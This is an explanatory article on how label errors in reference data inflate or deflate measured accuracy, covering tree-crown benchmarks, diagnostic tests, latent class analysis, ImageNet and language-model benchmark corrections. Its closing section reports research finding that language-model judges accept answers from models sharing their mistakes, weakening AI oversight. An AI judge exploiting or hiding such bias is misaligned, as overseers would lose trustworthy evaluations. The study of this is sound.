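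The sample also has to be random. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem using people's ratings of chatbot responses. The researchers made responses that users had rejected about twice as likely to be sampled as the others, then analysed the ratings as if the sample were random. The resulting bias was similar to that of a typical online survey of volunteers. They point out that it's impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether such a bias exists or whether a correction has worked. Choosing forest plots close to roads could cause the same problem if the trees there are easier to outline.

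Stehman and Foody suggest publishing the sample locations before anyone collects the data, so that others can see whether the field team moved or skipped any. They also recommend reporting how many locations the team couldn't reach.

The time between fieldwork and imaging matters because trees grow, fall and get cut down. Weinstein and colleagues' field teams outlined tree crowns in 2014 and 2015, but the benchmark's images date from 2018 and 2019. The researchers removed fallen and overgrown trees from the data but didn't enlarge the remaining outlines to allow for growth. Allen and colleagues avoided this problem by scanning each forest in the same summer as the drone flights.

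Position errors can affect measured accuracy as much as label errors do. The measured accuracy of the Wallonia map rose from 85% to 93% when Radoux and colleagues tolerated position errors of less than 5 metres, so more than half of the apparent errors were due to position. In an audit, a misplaced reference point near the edge of a forest could make a correct label and a correct prediction both look wrong.

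Finally, the reference has to define the object the same way the benchmark does. *A remote sensing derived data set of 100 million individual tree crowns* covers plants over 3 metres tall that are visible from the air. Field crews at the same network of US research sites record every trunk more than 10 centimetres thick, including those under other trees. Scoring the crowns against all those trunks would count every hidden tree as a miss. That is fair if the evaluator needs a total tree count, but not if the aim is to measure how well the model outlines visible crowns.

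### Comparing four kinds of reference

| | Field inventory | Tree register | Airborne lidar | Terrestrial laser scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Trunks measured on the ground | Tree positions recorded by inspectors | Canopy height, measured from above | Trunks and branches, measured from the ground |
| Typical errors | Inaccurate or missing positions | Trees planted or felled since the last update | Merged or split crowns, missing small trees | Hidden treetops, branches assigned to the wrong tree |
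| Sampling | Often a probability sample of plots | Managed trees in a town, few forests | Large areas, from which an evaluator can draw random plots | Small plots, which are costly to add |
| Date | Surveys can be years apart | Depends on the last inspection | Depends on the last flight | Can match a new drone flight |
| Alignment | Trunks may not lie under the centre of the crown | Same problem as field inventories | Can be accurate to less than a metre | Needs careful matching of individual branches |
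| Object | Trunks above a minimum thickness | Registered trees | Crown surfaces visible from above | Whole trees, or only the parts visible from above |

Field inventories and tree registers are good for checking whether a model finds the right trees, but much less useful for checking its outlines.

Airborne lidar can check crown outlines over large areas, especially for tall trees that stand apart. It is the least independent of the four because it views the forest from the same direction as the photographs. If a small tree is missing from the photograph, the labels and the lidar data, comparing them won't reveal the error.

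Terrestrial laser scanning gives the best evidence about crown edges in dense forest but covers the smallest area. An evaluator could use a field inventory to check tree detection at many random plots and scan a random subset of them to check the crown outlines.

### Are ground data too expensive?

Ground data cost too much and cover too few places for training, but measuring inflation takes far fewer labels. Stehman and Foody emphasise that precision depends on the number of items in the sample, not on the share of the region they cover. A random sample of 400 points is almost as informative about a country as about a county, provided that the labels are wrong equally often in both.

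The number needed depends mainly on how many labels are wrong. Rearranging the interval formula gives:

n = 1.96² × (D − I²) / d²

Here D is the expected share of items with either a shared error or an error only in the label, I is the expected inflation, and d is the acceptable margin of error. With the figures from the main example (D = 0.15 and I = 0.09), a margin of 5 points requires about 220 items and a margin of 3 points about 610. An evaluator can check fewer items when the labels are more accurate. If D is 0.05 and I is 0.03, about 210 items are enough for a margin of 3 points.

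The evaluator can then subtract the estimated inflation from the score on the full test set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses this method, called prediction-powered inference, for language models that grade other models' answers. The method averages many error-prone labels and subtracts their average error, measured on a smaller sample that also has trusted labels. Under the paper's assumptions, the result is unbiased whatever the size of the two samples.

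If the model in the main example scored 92% on 10,000 test items, its estimated true accuracy would be 92 − 9 = 83%, with a margin of 3.7 points. But the 400 trusted labels alone give the same estimate and margin, so the 10,000 cheap labels add almost nothing. *No Free Lunch* (2025) warns that the method doesn't always improve precision, particularly when the cheap labels are only weakly related to the truth. The method can help considerably when the cheap labels are better. If the sample had contained only 12 shared errors and 4 cases where only the label was wrong, combining the two sets would reduce the margin from 2.9 to 2.0 points. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating in advance how many trusted labels a study needs.

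A sample of 400 points may be enough for one overall estimate but not for a separate estimate for each of ten forest types. Plots also provide less information than the same number of scattered points, so a tree-detection audit may need dozens of plots. Some randomly chosen plots may be impossible to visit because they are on cliffs or the landowner refuses access.

Evaluators can reduce travel costs without giving up random sampling. They can group the points into clusters, which loses some precision, or divide the region by ease of access and sample the accessible parts more heavily. Stehman and Foody describe both approaches. Remote areas still need some visits, because labels there may be wrong more often, or in different ways, than those near a road.

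## Can true accuracy be estimated when every reference contains errors?

An independent reference isn't always available, for example when the trees have been felled since the photograph was taken. An evaluator can then try to correct the score by calculation. This works well if the label errors are unrelated to the model's errors, but otherwise it can make an inflated score even less accurate.

### Correcting for a known error rate

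Suppose there are two classes, a share e of the labels in each class is wrong, and the model errs independently of the labels. The model then agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong:

apparent accuracy = true accuracy × (1 − e) + (1 − true accuracy) × e

Solving this for true accuracy gives:

true accuracy = (apparent accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

In the earlier example with 1,000 items, 10% of the labels were wrong, and Model A scored 0.78 when its errors were independent. The formula gives (0.78 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.85, which is its true accuracy. When Model A shared all the label errors, it scored 0.95, and the formula gives 1.06. No model can be right 106% of the time, so with e correct, the assumption of independence must be false. (On a small test set, a result slightly above 1 could also be due to chance.)

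The formula can give a possible accuracy even when its assumption of independent errors is false. Model B also shared all the label errors and scored 0.90. The formula corrects this to 1.00, although Model B was right on only 80% of the items. The correction raises every score that is above 0.5, because independent label errors would have made the model look worse than it is. If shared errors have inflated such a score, the correction moves it further from the true accuracy.

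The evaluator also needs a good estimate of e. Model A's score of 0.78 implies a true accuracy of 0.81 if e is 5% and 0.90 if e is 15%. But if e is known and the errors are independent, the number of faulty labels needed to give as precise an estimate as one perfect label can be surprisingly low, as Lam and Stork found. For Model A, it is about 2.1.

### Correcting sensitivity and specificity

Medical researchers published corrections for an imperfect reference test as early as 1966. They work with sensitivity, which is the same as recall, and specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears. Separate corrections are useful because a reference often makes more errors in one class than in the other. Rearranging the equations of Subtil and colleagues for independent errors gives:

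true sensitivity = [s × P(test positive) − P(test positive, reference negative)] / [P(reference positive) + s − 1]

Here s is the specificity of the reference. In the earlier forest example, 1% of 10,000 points had lost their forest, and the reference was right 95% of the time in each class. The map labeled 1,570 points as forest loss, and the reference labeled 1,415 of those as no loss. In total, the reference labeled 590 points as forest loss. The formula gives (0.95 × 0.157 − 0.1415) / (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.85, which is the map's true recall, while its apparent recall is only 26%.

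However, the denominator is 0.009, so a tiny mistake in s has a large effect. The answer becomes 94% if the evaluator takes s to be 94.9%, and 78% if the evaluator takes it to be 95.1%. Measuring s to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 180,000 trusted labels. The correction is therefore of little use for very rare classes unless the reference almost never marks them by mistake.

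Real data can also contradict the assumption of independence. Obradović reanalysed a study in which 929 people with recent symptoms took both a rapid Covid-19 test and a laboratory test. The laboratory test was positive for 243 of them. If the laboratory test detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, as Obradović assumes, about 270 people were infected and the test missed 27. The rapid test detected 82% of the infections that the laboratory test detected, so if the two tests' errors were independent, it should also have detected about 22 of the 27. But only two people tested positive on the rapid test alone. The formula for specificity that assumes independent errors gives 1.03, which is impossible because specificity cannot exceed 1.

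### Calculating a range instead of a single number

Obradović drops the assumption of independence and calculates every accuracy compatible with the data, an approach called partial identification. It still requires knowing the reference's error rates, at least roughly.

The manufacturer's study of the same rapid test shows how this works. Of 460 people, 117 tested positive in the laboratory, and the rapid test found 99 of these. Under the same assumptions as before, 130 people were infected and the laboratory test missed 13 of them. Only five people tested positive on the rapid test but negative in the laboratory, so the rapid test found at most five of those 13. It therefore found between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections, which gives the earlier estimate that it missed between 20% and 23.9%.

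| Study group | Infections missed, compared with the laboratory test | Infections missed, estimated range |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's study, people with symptoms | 15.4% | 20.0–23.9% |
| Independent study, people with symptoms | 18.1% | 25.6–26.3% |
| Independent study, people without symptoms | 31.2% | 33.1–38.1% |

In all three groups, the original figure lies outside the range. For people without symptoms, this also requires assuming that the rapid test repeats at least half of the laboratory test's misses. Without that assumption, the range would be 28.8% to 38.1%. The ranges also depend on the 90% figure, which Obradović took from earlier studies, and they don't include the uncertainty from the limited number of patients.

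The ranges are narrow because so few people tested positive on the rapid test alone. But when the labels are 90% accurate and a model agrees with 90% of them, true accuracy can be anywhere from 80% to 100%, as explained earlier. If we assume that the model repeats at least half of the label errors in just one of the two classes, the top of Obradović's range falls only to 95%.

### Latent class analysis

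The methods described so far require a measured error rate for the reference. Latent class analysis is meant to work without one. Several imperfect classifiers label the same items, and the evaluator estimates each classifier's accuracy from how often they agree.

The calculation is simplest when each classifier is equally accurate in both of two classes. If classifiers 1 and 2 err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Writing a₁ and a₂ for their accuracies and c₁₂ for twice their rate of agreement minus 1, this gives:

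c₁₂ = (2a₁ − 1) × (2a₂ − 1)

With three classifiers there are three such equations and three unknown accuracies, so:

a₁ = ½ + ½ × √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The values of c are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, which give accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% for classifiers 1, 2 and 3. The equations also have a second solution of 10%, 20% and 30%, which the evaluator has to rule out by assuming that the classifiers are better than guessing.

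If there are two classes and accuracy can differ between them, three classifiers have six error rates, and the share of items in one class is a seventh unknown. Three classifiers can answer in eight combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data provide exactly seven independent figures. Two classifiers provide only three figures for five unknowns.

The standard latent class model assumes that a classifier has the same chance of error on every item in a class, and that the classifiers' errors are independent within each class. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), by Pepe and Janes, derives the general formulas for three tests and concludes that the formulas have no basis if independence fails. The results can be treated as true accuracies only if the hidden classes that the analysis finds also match the real ones.

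### Why classifiers trained on the same labels look too accurate

Suppose 10% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and the errors are systematic enough for a model to learn. Three networks trained on these labels each reproduce the label on 90% of the test items and differ from it independently of one another. Any two of them agree on 82% of the items (both match the label on 81% and both differ from it on 1%). The formula above gives an estimated accuracy of 90% for each network, but each is right on only 82% of the items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

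The analysis has estimated how well the networks reproduce the labels rather than their true accuracy. No one could detect this from the networks' answers, because three independent networks that were really 90% accurate would show the same pattern of agreement. Adding more networks trained on the same labels wouldn't help.

Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, explains when this happens. If the classifiers' answers depend on the truth only through the hidden class, and they are better than guessing at that class, the estimated error rates can't be higher than the true ones. Spencer gives an example in which 666 people took three hearing tests and researchers also had a much better reference:

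| Hearing test | False positives, latent class analysis | False positives, better reference | Missed cases, latent class analysis | Missed cases, better reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 40.1% | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| 2 | 13.3% | 36.0% | 23.8% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 31.2% | 53.7% | 10.2% | 24.9% |

Another of Spencer's examples is a survey that asked 954 graduates in three different ways whether they had ever received a D or an F. University records showed that two of the questions each missed about a quarter of those who had. Latent class analysis estimated that these questions missed only 2% and 1%, probably because someone who forgets or hides a bad grade does so however the question is asked.

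Foody suggests latent class analysis for remote sensing because running several classification methods on one image is easy. *Global and Local Assessment of Image Classification Quality* (Foody, 2022) uses the analysis to estimate a full table of a map's errors without ground data. But different algorithms are unlikely to err independently if they learned from the same labels, or if the image lacks the information needed to tell the classes apart.

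Choosing classifiers from different developers may not make their errors independent either. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) compared the answers of 32 language models with human labels on three data sets. All 32 disagreed with the label on 38, 8 and 4 items respectively. Independent errors would have produced far fewer than one such item. Some items may have been harder than others, but that also violates the standard model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that when language models judged other models' answers, those from different companies were about as correlated as those from the same company.

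### What do corrections for correlated errors require?

Researchers have extended latent class analysis to allow for correlated errors, but each correlation adds an unknown. With three classifiers, allowing every pair to have correlated errors in each class raises the number of unknowns from seven to 13. At least five classifiers are needed for the data to supply as many figures as there are unknowns (31 of each), even when correlations among three or more classifiers at once are ignored.

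Even with enough figures, the estimated accuracy can be wrong. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004), cited by Subtil and colleagues, found that models with different assumptions about the correlations can fit the same data equally well and give different accuracies. The evaluator then needs outside evidence to choose between the models.

Another approach needs only two classifiers to estimate accuracy, provided that two regions have different shares of forest and each classifier has the same error rates in both. Spencer describes a study that applied this idea to judges and juries, using 411 trials for burglary and car theft. It estimated that juries acquitted 19% of guilty defendants and that judges would have acquitted 1%. It also estimated that judges would have convicted 0% of innocent defendants, but with a standard error of 40 percentage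 points. The method also assumed that judge and jury erred independently, although they had heard the same evidence.

Adding more classifiers does not help estimate true accuracy without some assumption about how their errors are related. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) considers language models that sort texts into two classes, such as toxic and not toxic. It proves that, without such an assumption, the true share of toxic texts could be anything from 0% to 100%, because models whose answers are unrelated to the truth could have given the same answers.

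Separate measurements of the models' accuracy narrow the range of possible values for the true share of toxic texts. Suppose the models mark 30% of the texts as toxic, and separate tests have shown that they catch at least 90% of toxic texts and leave at least 90% of the others unmarked. The true share is then between 22% and 33%, according to the formulas of Chen and colleagues.

### Can an evaluator detect dependence without knowing the truth?

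*Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proposes two tests of whether classifiers' errors are independent, using only the classifiers' answers. The first applies the exact solution for three independent classifiers. That solution estimates the share of items in one class by solving a quadratic equation, so the estimate contains a square root. In any real sample, the share must be a ratio of two whole numbers, such as 300/1,000. If the square root is irrational, the classifiers' errors can't have been exactly independent in that sample.

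This test is too sensitive for most purposes. Even unrelated classifiers will be slightly correlated by chance in a finite sample, so the test will nearly always indicate dependence.

The second test uses four classifiers. Each belongs to three of the four possible trios, so the evaluator gets three estimates of its accuracy in each class. Large differences between the estimates suggest correlated errors. The team tried this on three small benchmarks, with classifiers that used different algorithms and were trained on largely separate data. On one benchmark, the estimates agreed to within about 1% and were close to the true values. On a set of 4,601 emails, the estimates were good for the class with small error correlations but inconsistent for the class with larger ones. However, the team reported the runs in which the classifiers were closest to independent, so these results don't show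 how well the test works on typical models.

The team conjectured that if all four trios give the same estimates, the errors are uncorrelated. The earlier example of networks trained on the same labels shows that this isn't always true. If four such networks deviate from the labels independently, the trios will give consistent estimates of how well each network reproduces the labels, even though the networks share the label errors. An evaluator can therefore use inconsistent estimates as evidence that errors are dependent, but can't rule out dependence when the estimates are consistent.

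### When is new reference data still necessary?

An evaluator can correct for reference errors without collecting new data if they know where the errors come from and have good reason to think that the model doesn't share them, as with small errors in the position of reference points. *About the Pitfall of Erroneous Validation Data* (2020) simulated such errors with a land-cover map of Wallonia. Moving the reference points by up to 1.5 pixels lowered the measured accuracy of a 93.3% accurate map by 9.7 percentage points. A correction based on how often such a shift changes the label reduced the bias to 0.35 points. The simulation calculated that frequency from a map it treated as the truth, but a real evaluator would have to estimate it.

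A correction may be unnecessary if the evaluator only wants to know which of several models is best, because independent errors in the reference left the simulated maps in the right order. But when the reference shared errors with one map, that map always ranked first, even when its true accuracy was 12.5 points below that of the best map.

The most useful approach for wrong labels, as opposed to misplaced points, combined imperfect labels with a smaller set of trusted ones. The simulations had 800 points with imperfect labels, 100 of which also had trusted labels. The method made one estimate that assumed independent errors and another that didn't, then used the 100 points to decide how much weight to give each. Its typical error in overall accuracy was 2.9 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for the trusted labels alone and 4.9 for the uncorrected score. But in 12 of the 48 cases, the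 trusted labels alone gave a smaller error, mainly when the map was very accurate and the reference was poor.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) introduces a correction that needs no trusted labels, but recommends methods that use trusted labels when they can be obtained and it is doubtful that the label errors are independent. Independence is usually doubtful for labels drawn from photographs, so relabelling a random sample is much safer than relying on a correction.

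In tree detection, none of these methods can reveal a tree that every annotator and model missed, because agreement on the other trees can't show that this one exists.

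## Do the same faults occur in general image, medical and language benchmarks?

Wrong labels are common in other benchmarks too, but they often lower a model's score there rather than raise it. The difference seems to depend largely on the model's training data. A tree-detection model usually trains on outlines drawn in the same way as the test outlines. A large language model learns mainly from huge amounts of general text, so it is less likely to repeat one annotator's mistakes. Wrong labels raise its score only if it repeats more of them than it corrects. This can happen if it has memorised the answers or shares a bias with whoever or whatever produced them.

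### Photographs of everyday objects

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. For each set, a model estimated the probability of each possible label for items it had not trained on. The team used these estimates to work out how often each class was mistaken for each other class, and flagged the labels that were least likely according to the model. Five online workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the largest sets. The team counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

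The workers rejected about half of the flagged labels. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for sketches. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, it was about 6%.

These figures are minimums because the method finds only labels that a model contradicts and misses errors that the model shares. When experts checked 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the method had not flagged, they found a problem with 16% of the labels. In more than half of those cases, though, the original label was acceptable and another label also fitted.

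Correcting the labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models. But on only the images whose labels were corrected, the ranking almost reversed. NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a much smaller one, rose from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels more thoroughly.

The reversal probably overstates this effect. A model predicts only one label per image, so the more of the wrong labels it reproduces, the fewer of these images it can get right. The team also used a ResNet-50 to flag the images, and corrected a label only when most workers preferred the one that model predicted. A ResNet-50 was therefore almost certain to do well on the corrected labels, and it came second. ResNet-18 has a similar design and probably benefited too.

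Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, avoided this selection problem by relabelling all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, which researchers normally use as a test set. Seven trained annotators marked every object that a viewer would notice immediately. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8% showed nothing from any ImageNet class. The table gives the percentage accuracy of four of the ten models tested, excluding images with no valid class.

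| Model | Main training | Original labels | New labels | One class, original label right | One class, original label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | General text and images | 72.5 | 77.6 | 80.9 | 46.1 |
| SigLIP2-g | Images with captions | 86.7 | 89.0 | 94.2 | 42.6 |
| EfficientNetV2 | ImageNet labels | 87.1 | 88.2 | 93.8 | 36.7 |
| EVA-02 | ImageNet labels, after other training | 91.3 | 91.4 | 96.9 | 35.6 |

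The last two columns use the new labels. EVA-02 was the most accurate model where the original label was right, but GPT-5.4 did better where the original label was wrong. This would be expected if EVA-02 had learned some of the original labellers' mistakes. EfficientNetV2 also fell from third to fifth in the ranking.

Wrong labels affected EVA-02's score, even though the total hardly changed. Of the 48,114 images in the comparison, 4,150 had a wrong original label. The published accuracies imply that EVA-02 was right on about 1,400 of these and repeated the wrong label on at least 1,370. The true number of repeated labels is almost certainly higher, because the new scoring also accepts any of several objects in an image. EVA-02 must have gained some credit from that change, and its total could stay the same only if it lost as much credit for answers that matched wrong labels. The wrong labels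 therefore probably raised its score a little, while the rule of one label per image lowered it.

Wrong labels and single-label scoring both lowered GPT-5.4's score. Correcting wrong labels can account for at most 3.8 points of its 5.1-point gain. The rest comes from images where the original label was right but the new scoring also accepts another answer. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) also cites single-label scoring as one cause of the 11–14% drop in accuracy that models show on ImageNetV2, a newer test set collected in the same way.

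The new labels may slightly favour some models. Annotators could see suggestions from a model trained on captioned images and, in a later check, from multimodal language models. Volkov and colleagues accept that these suggestions may have influenced the annotators. Models of those two types also gained the most from the relabelling.

The method of correction matters as well, because an evaluator who only adds accepted answers can never lower a score and so can never find inflation. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on part of ImageNet-Hard. Accepting the new labels alongside the old ones raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 70.5%. Accepting only the new labels produced the one-point change mentioned earlier, because the model gained credit for 26% of its original errors but lost it for 13% of its original successes, where the object it had named was not in the picture.

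### Medical exams and medical images

*From Small to Large* (2026) tested twelve language models on medical exam questions, then used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to audit 612 answers in the key. The auditor answered each question itself before judging the key's answer. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then re-examined every objection. The two rejected or questioned 125 of the 612 answers.

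Removing those faulty questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that one of two tied models moved slightly ahead.

However, the way the audited questions were selected made higher scores likely after the audit. All but 60 were questions that every model had missed or on which the four leading models disagreed. Removing questions that models often miss raises their scores even if the answer key is right. If the key and all twelve models gave the same wrong answer to a question, the audit could include that question only among the other 60.

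The auditor may also share the models' mistakes. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models missed, at least eight chose the same answer. The reviewer upheld the objection to the key for 59 of these questions, and its own answer matched the models' answer on 45. The key may be wrong in those cases, or the models may share a misconception with the auditor. Doctors would have to review the questions to find out, and the researchers have released them for that purpose.

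Reference labels for medical images often come from a radiologist's reading or written report, and an exam audit can't show whether those labels have the same faults. A CT scan or biopsy of the same patients would be the equivalent of the laser scans.

The choice of patients could bias even a comparison with these stronger tests. Doctors usually order a CT scan or biopsy because something looks suspicious. Patients whose disease went unnoticed on the X-ray are therefore less likely to have the stronger test, yet they are the ones for whom the model and the radiologist may have made the same mistake. A fair comparison needs patients who had both tests regardless of what the X-ray showed.

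The closest medical evidence is Obradović's Covid-19 example, in which a rapid test looked more accurate than it was, probably because the laboratory test used as its reference depended on similar swabs. Labels read from X-rays could inflate a model's score in the same way. If a tumour is hidden behind the heart, neither the radiologist nor the model can see it in the image, so the model's miss would be scored as correct.

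### Text labels and the people who wrote them

Wrong labels raised one system's score and lowered another's in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether systems could choose the dictionary sense that fits a word in its sentence. For example, the benchmark labelled the "auctioned fields" that companies were bidding for as farmland, but three lexicographers agreed that they were oil or mineral fields.

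The team scored the same predictions against the original labels, an earlier correction, and their own further correction. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 4,861 items.

| System | Original labels | Earlier correction | Further correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| ConSeC (specialised system) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| SANDWiCH (specialised system) | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |

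SANDWiCH was slightly ahead of the language models on the original labels but about 10 points behind them after both corrections. Its score fell by 1.4 points, so if the corrections are right, it had gained more from repeating wrong labels than it had lost by contradicting them. The wrong labels had lowered GPT-5.5's measured accuracy by 10 points.

Training on faulty labels probably explains part of this contrast. Philippov and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to relabel SemCor, the standard training text for specialised systems, which changed 21% of the labels. They then retrained three older systems, including ConSeC but not SANDWiCH, on the new labels without changing their design. Accuracy rose by 2.4 to 3.4 points on the original test labels and by 5.3 to 6.2 points on the earlier corrected ones, so errors in the original test labels had hidden about half of the improvement.

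The gain came entirely from words used in one of their less common senses. The old training labels had apparently given the most common sense too often, and the systems had learned to do the same. A tree-detection model can learn to merge crowns in a similar way.

The further correction may favour language models somewhat, because the team used a panel built around GPT-5.5 to choose which labels to review. The panel selected 363 of 4,917 items, and the lexicographers changed the labels of 211 of them. Any wrong labels that the panel accepted were left in place. But the choice of items can't account for most of the gain. Claude Fable 5 came out after the panel had made its selection, and the further correction raised its score by 3.3 points, compared with 3.8 for GPT-5.5.

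Even when every label is correct, a model can score higher by learning the habits of the people who wrote a benchmark's questions. Geva and colleagues found this in 2019 by leaving some question writers out of the training data. Correcting the answer key would not reveal this problem, which is closer to leakage than to label error. Their model was trained on each data set it was tested on. Many current language models answer benchmark questions without such training, so they have less opportunity to learn a particular writer's habits.

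### What happens when experts correct an answer key?

Most of the recent benchmark corrections have raised language models' scores. The cleanest comparisons test the same model on the original and corrected benchmarks, as *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) does for workplace tasks. GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the corrected one, although the corrections affected only about 14% of the tasks.

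MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, is a better-known case. *Jais 3* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors, enough to change the ranking of models in the worst-affected subjects. The paper also reports that wrong answers in the key of ArabicMMLU, a similar test in Arabic, limit the achievable score to about 96%. A model that scored much higher would have to repeat some of the wrong answers.

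Physics benchmarks have shown much larger changes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review apparent model errors on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 of 308 apparent errors to faulty questions or reference solutions, 95 to the automatic grader and 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

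| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 47.0% → 75.7% | 41.0% → 64.9% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 53.5% → 85.2% | 50.5% → 78.1% |
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 39.5% → 87.6% | 46.5% → 89.9% |

On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol moved from last of the three to first, mainly because its correct answers had more often been in a form the grader didn't recognise.

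The rise on HLE-Physics is harder to interpret. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and removed the 86 they judged faulty. Removing any 86 failed questions from the 202 would raise a score of 47.3% to about 82%, even if all 86 were sound. The evidence that the questions were faulty is therefore the physicists' judgement, not the size of the increase. They also didn't review the questions the model had apparently got right, so they couldn't find cases where its answer matched an incorrect answer in the benchmark.

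CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and other condensed matter, provides better evidence. The experts reviewed its questions whether or not the model had answered them correctly, repairing 29 and removing only one. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose by 26 points. Some of this rise may be due to clearer questions, since many repairs added a missing assumption.

Repairs can also introduce faults. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models rewrote badly written questions. The share of questions with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but an automatic checker found new flaws in more than half of the rewritten questions.

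### Has the model memorised the key, or does it share the bias?

A strong model usually loses credit when the answer key is wrong, because it is likely to give the right answer. If its answers match the key's errors much more often than chance would predict, it may have seen the key during training, or it may have learned the same misconception that misled the person who wrote the key.

Suppose experts have found 200 four-option questions whose answer key is wrong. A model is wrong on 10% of similar questions and, when it is wrong, picks each of the three wrong options equally often. By chance, it would match the wrong key about 7 times (200 × 0.10 / 3). If it matches 60 times, chance is not a plausible explanation.

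The comparison questions have to be as difficult as the 200 questions. If those 200 are unusually hard, and the model gets 40% of questions of that difficulty wrong, the expected number is about 27. Some wrong options are also more plausible than others. A model that has not seen the key may still choose the same wrong option as the question writer because they share a bias, rather than by chance.

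Several tests can help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | Likely result if the model memorised the key | Likely result if it shares a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the question | It repeats the wrong answer less often | It repeats the wrong answer |
| Ask a new question about the same point | It answers correctly | It makes the same mistake |
| Use a model trained before the key was published | It has no special tendency to match the key | It may match the key |
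| Look at slips that no reasoning would produce, such as a mistyped option letter | It repeats them | It matches them only by chance |

Models can memorise benchmark questions because many of them are online. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched large collections of web text for benchmark questions, and most of those it found appeared with their answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found 13.8% of a sample of MMLU questions online, and models' accuracy fell by 7.0 points on average when the questions were reworded indirectly. Some of that fall might be because the new wording was harder.

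*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each model's performance on an original question with its performance on a paraphrase that tests the same skill, so differences in ability between older and newer models don't distort the result. It reports that contamination raised scores but seldom changed the models' ranking.

Rewording a question won't always detect memorisation, because a model may have learned the wrong answer from several differently worded sources and repeat it under any phrasing. The two explanations can also overlap, since the question writer may have copied a textbook's mistake into the answer key and the model may have learned it from the same book.

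GPT-5.5's accuracy on word meanings rose by 10 points after experts corrected the labels. A model that had mostly memorised the old labels would have lost accuracy, so memorised labels can't have been the main source of GPT-5.5's answers, although it could still have memorised some of them.

### Language models as judges

Shared bias is especially important when a language model judges other models' answers. Without an answer key, the judge relies on its own knowledge, so it tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

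Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that make similar mistakes. They needed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy, because two very accurate models will agree on most questions even if their errors are unrelated. In its simplest form, the measure is:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

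Expected agreement is how often the two models would give the same answer if their errors were independent. If each is right on 80% of four-option questions, both would be right on 64% and they would choose the same wrong option on about 1.3%, so they should agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 75%, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A similarity of 0 means they agree no more often than chance, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

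The team compared nine judges with 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question twice, once with options and once in their own words. The team used the multiple-choice answers to calculate the similarity scores and check accuracy, while the judges marked the free answers without seeing a reference solution. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

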